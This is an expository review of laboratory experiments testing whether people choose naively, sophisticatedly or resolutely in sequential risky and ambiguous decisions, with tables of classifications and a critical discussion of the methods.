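Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a decision tree with the same structure as McClennen's illustration. The subject first chooses between a gamble and a lottery. The gamble has a 25% chance of paying £31 and otherwise pays £1. The lottery has a 75% chance of paying nothing and a 25% chance of letting the subject choose between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50.

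Suppose she prefers the sure £30 to the 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances of winning by the same number reverses the preference. If she also prefers the 20% chance of £50 to the gamble, her type determines her moves. But expected utility maximizers can make most of the same moves:

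| Chooser | Choice at the start | Choice after the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | lottery | £30 |
| Sophisticated | gamble | (never gets there) |
| Resolute | lottery | chance of £50 |
| Cautious expected utility maximizer | gamble | (never gets there) |
| Bold expected utility maximizer | lottery | chance of £50 |

Only the naive chooser's moves can be told apart from those of the other two types, and they could also be mistakes. Hey and Lotito note that people asked the same question twice give different answers 25% to 35% of the time.

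Experimenters can't reliably learn a subject's plan by asking her. She has no reason to answer honestly unless the answer binds her, and if it does, she no longer has a later choice to make. The question may also prompt her to plan when she otherwise wouldn't have.

Asking a subject how much she values each of two decision trees avoids these problems. One is the lottery followed by a choice, and the other is a single choice, made at the start, between a 20% chance of £50 and a 25% chance of £30. Both trees offer the same two prospects. A naive or resolute subject values them equally because she expects to get the chance of £50 from either. A sophisticated subject values the first tree less because she foresees that she will take the £30 after the lottery. The difference between her two valuations is the most she would pay for a binding order. If a subject values the trees equally, her choice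 after the lottery shows whether she is naive or resolute.

### Does a risk already run affect the next choice?

Researchers can also test the conditions on sequential choice without classifying anyone. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used four principles of dynamic choice to compare explanations of the effect, and paid their subjects real money. They found violations of timing independence, which requires a person to make the same choice whether she decides before or after a chance event. Resolute choosers and expected utility maximizers satisfy this principle, but naive and sophisticated choosers with common-ratio preferences do not. The violations therefore suggest that at least some subjects were not resolute.

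In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso elicited preferences for three problems that differed only in when people learned the results of chance events, and concluded that people violate timing independence. A naive or resolute chooser should be indifferent between such problems, since both expect to carry out their plans. The finding may therefore indicate foresight, though people may also care about how long they have to wait for news.

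The 1998 experiment had a weakness that two of the same researchers tried to correct. In the first version of *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) noted that the earlier subjects had shown only a weak common ratio effect. Without that effect, a subject's plan and her later preference don't conflict. Their new experiment tested separability with a larger group, and they reported it in full in Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), *Are Bygones Bygones?*

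The 377 subjects, mostly students at Nottingham, each faced one paid task that ended in a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group made this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares, knowing that six of them would end the task with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of eight squares, knowing that one of the eight would end the task with nothing. Both of these groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

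| History | Subjects | Reached the choice | Took the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One risk | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six risks | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

Resolute subjects with common-ratio preferences would have taken the risky option more often after a prior risk, because they would have compared a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8. In fact, subjects took it slightly less often, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

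These subjects did have common-ratio preferences. In hypothetical questions after the task, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. When the researchers asked the 144 people who had made the paid choice to explain it, only four mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

Survivors might have become more cautious because they felt they shouldn't push their luck, which would have hidden some resolute behaviour. The researchers included the six-risk version partly to detect this, since surviving six picks should feel luckier than surviving one. But subjects were no more cautious after six risks than after one.

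The result also gives a rough idea of how many people could have been resolute. If scaling down the chances moves 35% of people to the risky option, and 40% of people are resolute whatever their preferences, then a prior risk should have raised the share of risky choices by about 14 percentage points. The share fell by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. This fits poorly with 40% of people being resolute but well with 20% or fewer. The calculation is rough because the paid task divided the chances by four and the hypothetical questions didn't. According to the 2005 version, halving the chances had no effect with these stakes.

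The television game show *Deal or No Deal* provides similar evidence with much larger prizes. One analysis suggested that contestants' willingness to take risks depends on their earlier luck. Cubitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether separability holds, because lucky and unlucky contestants have different prizes left and receive different offers.

Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same subjects problems that tested independence, dynamic consistency, separability and reduction, and varied both the probabilities and the prizes. The probabilities mattered most for violations of reduction and dynamic consistency, while the prizes mattered most for violations of separability. More than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the other three conditions. Nebout and Dubois conclude that preferences between single-stage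 lotteries predict sequential choices less well than theorists might expect.

Noise alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose an expected utility maximizer makes four related choices:

1. a straight choice between two prospects;
2. the same choice after a chance event;
3. the same choice with a decision required before the event;
4. a choice between the corresponding single-stage lotteries.

Separability, dynamic consistency and reduction each require two neighbouring answers to match, and independence requires the first answer to match the last. If the first and last answers match, the number of mismatches between neighbouring answers must be even. So a subject who satisfies independence but violates any of the other three conditions must violate exactly two of them. If she errs 18% of the time, her answers to a repeated question will differ about 30% of the time, and she will show this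 pattern about a quarter of the time.

### Inferring types from bids

Hey and Lotito tried to classify individuals while allowing for such errors. They had 50 students at the University of York make choices in twelve trees and bid for them. The trees came in three sets of four, with prizes of up to £150. Each set contained the full tree with the gamble and the lottery, the lottery by itself, and two trees that required a single choice at the start.

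Subjects sat in groups of five and had 15 minutes to consider each set and practise playing it. The experimenters then picked one tree at random and sold it to the highest bidder in the group for the second-highest bid, which gives people reason to bid what a tree is worth to them. Everyone also received £20. Few subjects would have reached the later choices by chance, so the experimenters secretly fixed the draws to get subjects there, and they admit that this was deception.

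The researchers fitted a rank-dependent utility function, a close relative of risk-weighted utility, to each subject's twelve bids and twelve choices. They fitted it three times, assuming the subject was naive, then resolute, then sophisticated, and picked the type under which the answers were most likely.

| Type | All 50 subjects | The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
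| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The number of resolute subjects surprised the researchers, who had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest that 15 minutes with each set gave people time to work out a strategy and see that it was worth keeping. The scarcity of sophisticated subjects also matters for economic models of people who change their minds over time, which usually assume sophistication.

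But some of the classifications are close, which a count of best-fitting types doesn't show. Hey and Lotito give a formula for turning the fits into probabilities, starting from equal odds on each type. Applying it to their figures gives subject 3 about a 72% probability of being resolute. Subject 8, whom they classify as naive, has a 34% probability of being naive, 33% of being resolute and 33% of being sophisticated. Subjects also had little at stake in any one tree, because with twelve trees and five bidders, a given choice had on average a one in sixty chance of affecting a subject's earnings.

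### Dividing €40 in two stages

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, replaced choices between gambles with a task that reveals more about each subject. In each of 27 problems, the subject divides €40 between Left and Right. A random draw selects one side, and she loses what she put on the other. She then divides what is left between a new Left and Right, and a second draw selects one of those in the same way. All the probabilities are on the screen from the start. The subject is paid what she won in one problem picked at random.

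The researchers calculated what each type should do in every problem. Take a problem in which Left has a 60% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at the second if Left came up before. Someone who is moderately averse to risk and gives too little weight to large probabilities of doing better should divide the money as follows:

| Type | Put on Left at first | Put on Left again |
|---|---|---|
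| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |
| Sophisticated | €23.64 | €16.31 |

The naive and resolute types begin with the same division because both expect to follow the same plan. The myopic type treats the first stage as if it settled her payment, so the later 80% chance doesn't affect her first decision.

Hey and Panaccione tested 71 subjects in Rome and again fitted each type to each subject's decisions. They also checked whether the best type fitted significantly better than the others:

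| Type | Best fit, all 71 subjects | Significantly best at the 5% level | Best fit, 35 subjects clearly not maximizing expected utility | Significantly best at the 1% level, same 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 39 | 22 | 24 | 14 |
| Sophisticated | 16 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Naive | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Myopic | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Unclassified | 0 | 35 | 0 | 19 |

About half the subjects can't be assigned to a type at the 5% level, but the resolute type is the most common however strict the test. Hey and Panaccione also tested the method on 100 simulated subjects of each type. It identified every naive and resolute subject and 97 of the sophisticated ones, but misclassified 30 of the myopic ones, 12 of them as resolute. The simulated subjects all had the same moderate preferences and made only modest errors. The method would be less reliable for people whose preferences are closer to expected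 utility or whose choices are more erratic.

The task may also make people look more thoughtful than they are. Someone who simply divides her money in proportion to the probabilities behaves exactly like an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility, so her decisions at the two stages agree even though she never looked ahead.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 157 subjects with a version of Ellsberg's problem. A bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, with the same mix in both halves. Subjects chose which colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and which to bet on if it was even, for a prize of €10.

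Someone who dislikes unknown odds can bet on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones. Exactly 67 cards then win, whatever the mix, whereas only 66 win if she bets on red both times. But once she learns that the card is odd, a bet on blue has unknown odds, and red looks safer. The experimenters let subjects choose again at that point. They tested separability by comparing this choice with a bet on a separate bag, where subjects had learned nothing beforehand.

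Of the 51 subjects who were averse to ambiguity, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. The difference was larger among the 22 who had chosen the mixed bet. Seventeen of them switched to red after learning whether the card was odd or even, and only four kept their original colour. An earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) had a similar result, though its subjects only imagined receiving the information. In both experiments, 73% of all subjects satisfied separability.

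These results count against spontaneous resoluteness. They don't show whether people were naive or sophisticated, because the subjects in Bleichrodt's experiment didn't know they would choose again. The subjects therefore couldn't predict what they would choose later, and had no reason to resolve to stick to a plan.

Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, told subjects about the second decision in advance. A transparent machine kept 20 coloured balls in motion, so that subjects could see the colours but couldn't count the balls. In each of 60 problems, subjects divided tokens among red, blue and yellow, learned one colour that had not come up, and could then redistribute the tokens they had placed on the other two. A simulated draw determined the eliminated colour, so that subjects wouldn't learn the real proportions as they went along. One problem, chosen at random,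 determined each subject's payment.

Georgalos rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the 58 subjects. Among those who were not neutral towards ambiguity, he classified most as sophisticated, a few as naive and very few as resolute. Hey and Panaccione had found almost the reverse with known probabilities.

*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, adapted Hey and Panaccione's task for unknown probabilities. Economics students in Bari worked through 35 problems that showed boxes of moving coloured squares instead of percentages. Half could earn up to €20, and the other half made the same decisions without payment. The researchers included expected utility as a separate type and left out the naive type.

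| Type | 58 paid subjects | 58 unpaid subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33 | 39 |
| Resolute | 21 | 14 |
| Myopic | 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0 |

Caferra and colleagues conclude that paying subjects makes them more attentive to ambiguity and moves some of them from expected utility to resolute choice. They report that the shift is statistically significant, but in a standard comparison of 21 resolute subjects out of 58 with 14 out of 58, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

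The researchers' estimates raise a more serious doubt. Their model of a resolute subject reduces to expected utility if the subject perceives no ambiguity, so it should fit everyone about as well as expected utility does, apart from a small penalty for its extra parameters. Yet it ranked last of the four models for 34 of the paid subjects, often by a wide margin. More than a dozen of these subjects have the same four estimates, perhaps because the computer's search for the best fit never left its starting point.

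The subjects whom the model fits best are puzzling too. No subject's estimated uncertainty about the probabilities exceeds 5% of the true values, and a resolute person with so little uncertainty should behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer. It is therefore unclear what the label "resolute" identifies in this experiment.

### Why do the answers differ?

Excluding subjects who appear to maximize expected utility makes the classifications easier to compare, because the types differ only for the other subjects. The naive column includes myopic subjects.

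| Study | Subjects counted | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 28 | 54% | 43% | 4% |
| Hey and Panaccione | 35 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 25 | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 19 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Georgalos | (share not comparable) | few | very few | most |

In all three of Hey's experiments, resolute choice was common and sophisticated choice was not. Georgalos found the opposite, and there was also little sign of resolute choice in the tests that compare the same choice with and without a history. Georgalos's use of unknown probabilities can't explain the disagreement, because Caferra and colleagues used them too, and Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer used known ones.

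The opportunity to plan may explain part of it. Hey and Lotito's subjects spent 45 minutes studying and practising with twelve trees, and Hey and Panaccione's had to wait 45 seconds before confirming each first decision. The subjects who picked squares in Nottingham played once and had no particular reason to make a plan, while Bleichrodt's didn't know they would need one. People may be able to follow a plan even if they don't make one spontaneously. But Georgalos's subjects had 60 problems in which to practise, and very few became resolute.

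How people are classified also depends on the preferences they are assumed to have. None of the experiments that sort people into types observed a plan directly. Hey and Panaccione used a formula for a subject's attitude to risk to calculate what she must have planned, and called her resolute if her second decision fitted that plan. If the formula is wrong, for example about her attitude to a single 80% chance, she may fit the resolute pattern best even if she never planned. Estimating the formula separately for each subject makes this error less likely, but with at most 54 decisions from each person, Hey and Panaccione had to keep the formula simple.

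Paying for only one problem out of 27 creates a subtler difficulty, because it turns the whole session into one large decision tree. Treating each problem separately assumes that the other 26 don't affect it, which is a form of separability. A thoroughly resolute subject would make one plan for the whole session, and her decision in any single problem might then look like an error or like another type's choice. Cubitt and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one paid task. Their design has the cleanest incentives, but it can't classify individuals because it yields at most one paid choice from each.

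A more decisive experiment would combine these designs. Experimenters would measure each person's preferences when everything is settled at the start, tell her about the later choice, offer to sell her a binding order, and observe what she does without one. A sophisticated person would buy the order. A naive person and a resolute person would both refuse it, but after the chance event the naive person would abandon her plan while the resolute person carried hers out.

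### Can people be resolute?

Experiments give some reason to think that people can carry out a resolute plan, though Jaffray and others worry that they may be psychologically unable to. In Hey and Panaccione's strictest test, 14 of the 35 subjects who clearly departed from expected utility fitted the resolute type significantly better than any other. Unless the researchers misclassified them by assuming the wrong formula, these 14 kept to plans that they would have revised if they had chosen afresh, with nothing to bind them and only a few euros at stake.

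It is harder to show that people who kept to a plan acted against a preference. Someone who follows Machina's rule still prefers the planned option after the chance event, and someone whose preferences change when she adopts a plan no longer wants to depart from it. Both make the same choices as someone who carries out her plan despite preferring to depart from it. Asking subjects for their reasons might help, but when Cubitt and colleagues did so, all except four of the people they asked gave reasons that concerned only the future.

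The experiments also lasted only minutes and involved modest sums. Rabinowicz thinks resolve is stronger over short periods than long ones, so a student who sticks to her division of €40 may still abandon a plan for her pension. Failure to keep a plan in the laboratory would be just as hard to generalize from, since people might try harder if their savings depended on it.

Even perfect data on what people do would not show that resolute choice is rational. If being common justified a way of choosing, Hey and Lotito's results would justify naive choice, which leads to a prospect worse in every respect than one the subject turned down. Similarly, most subjects in Nottingham ignored the risks they had survived, but that doesn't make separability a requirement of reason.

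Measuring who does best would not help either, since McClennen and his critics disagree about whether to judge by a subject's earlier or later preferences. Hey and Panaccione face the same question when they consider policy. They suggest tentatively ("But who knows?") that the state may have less need to intervene if most people are resolute, provided that people's first preferences are their true ones.
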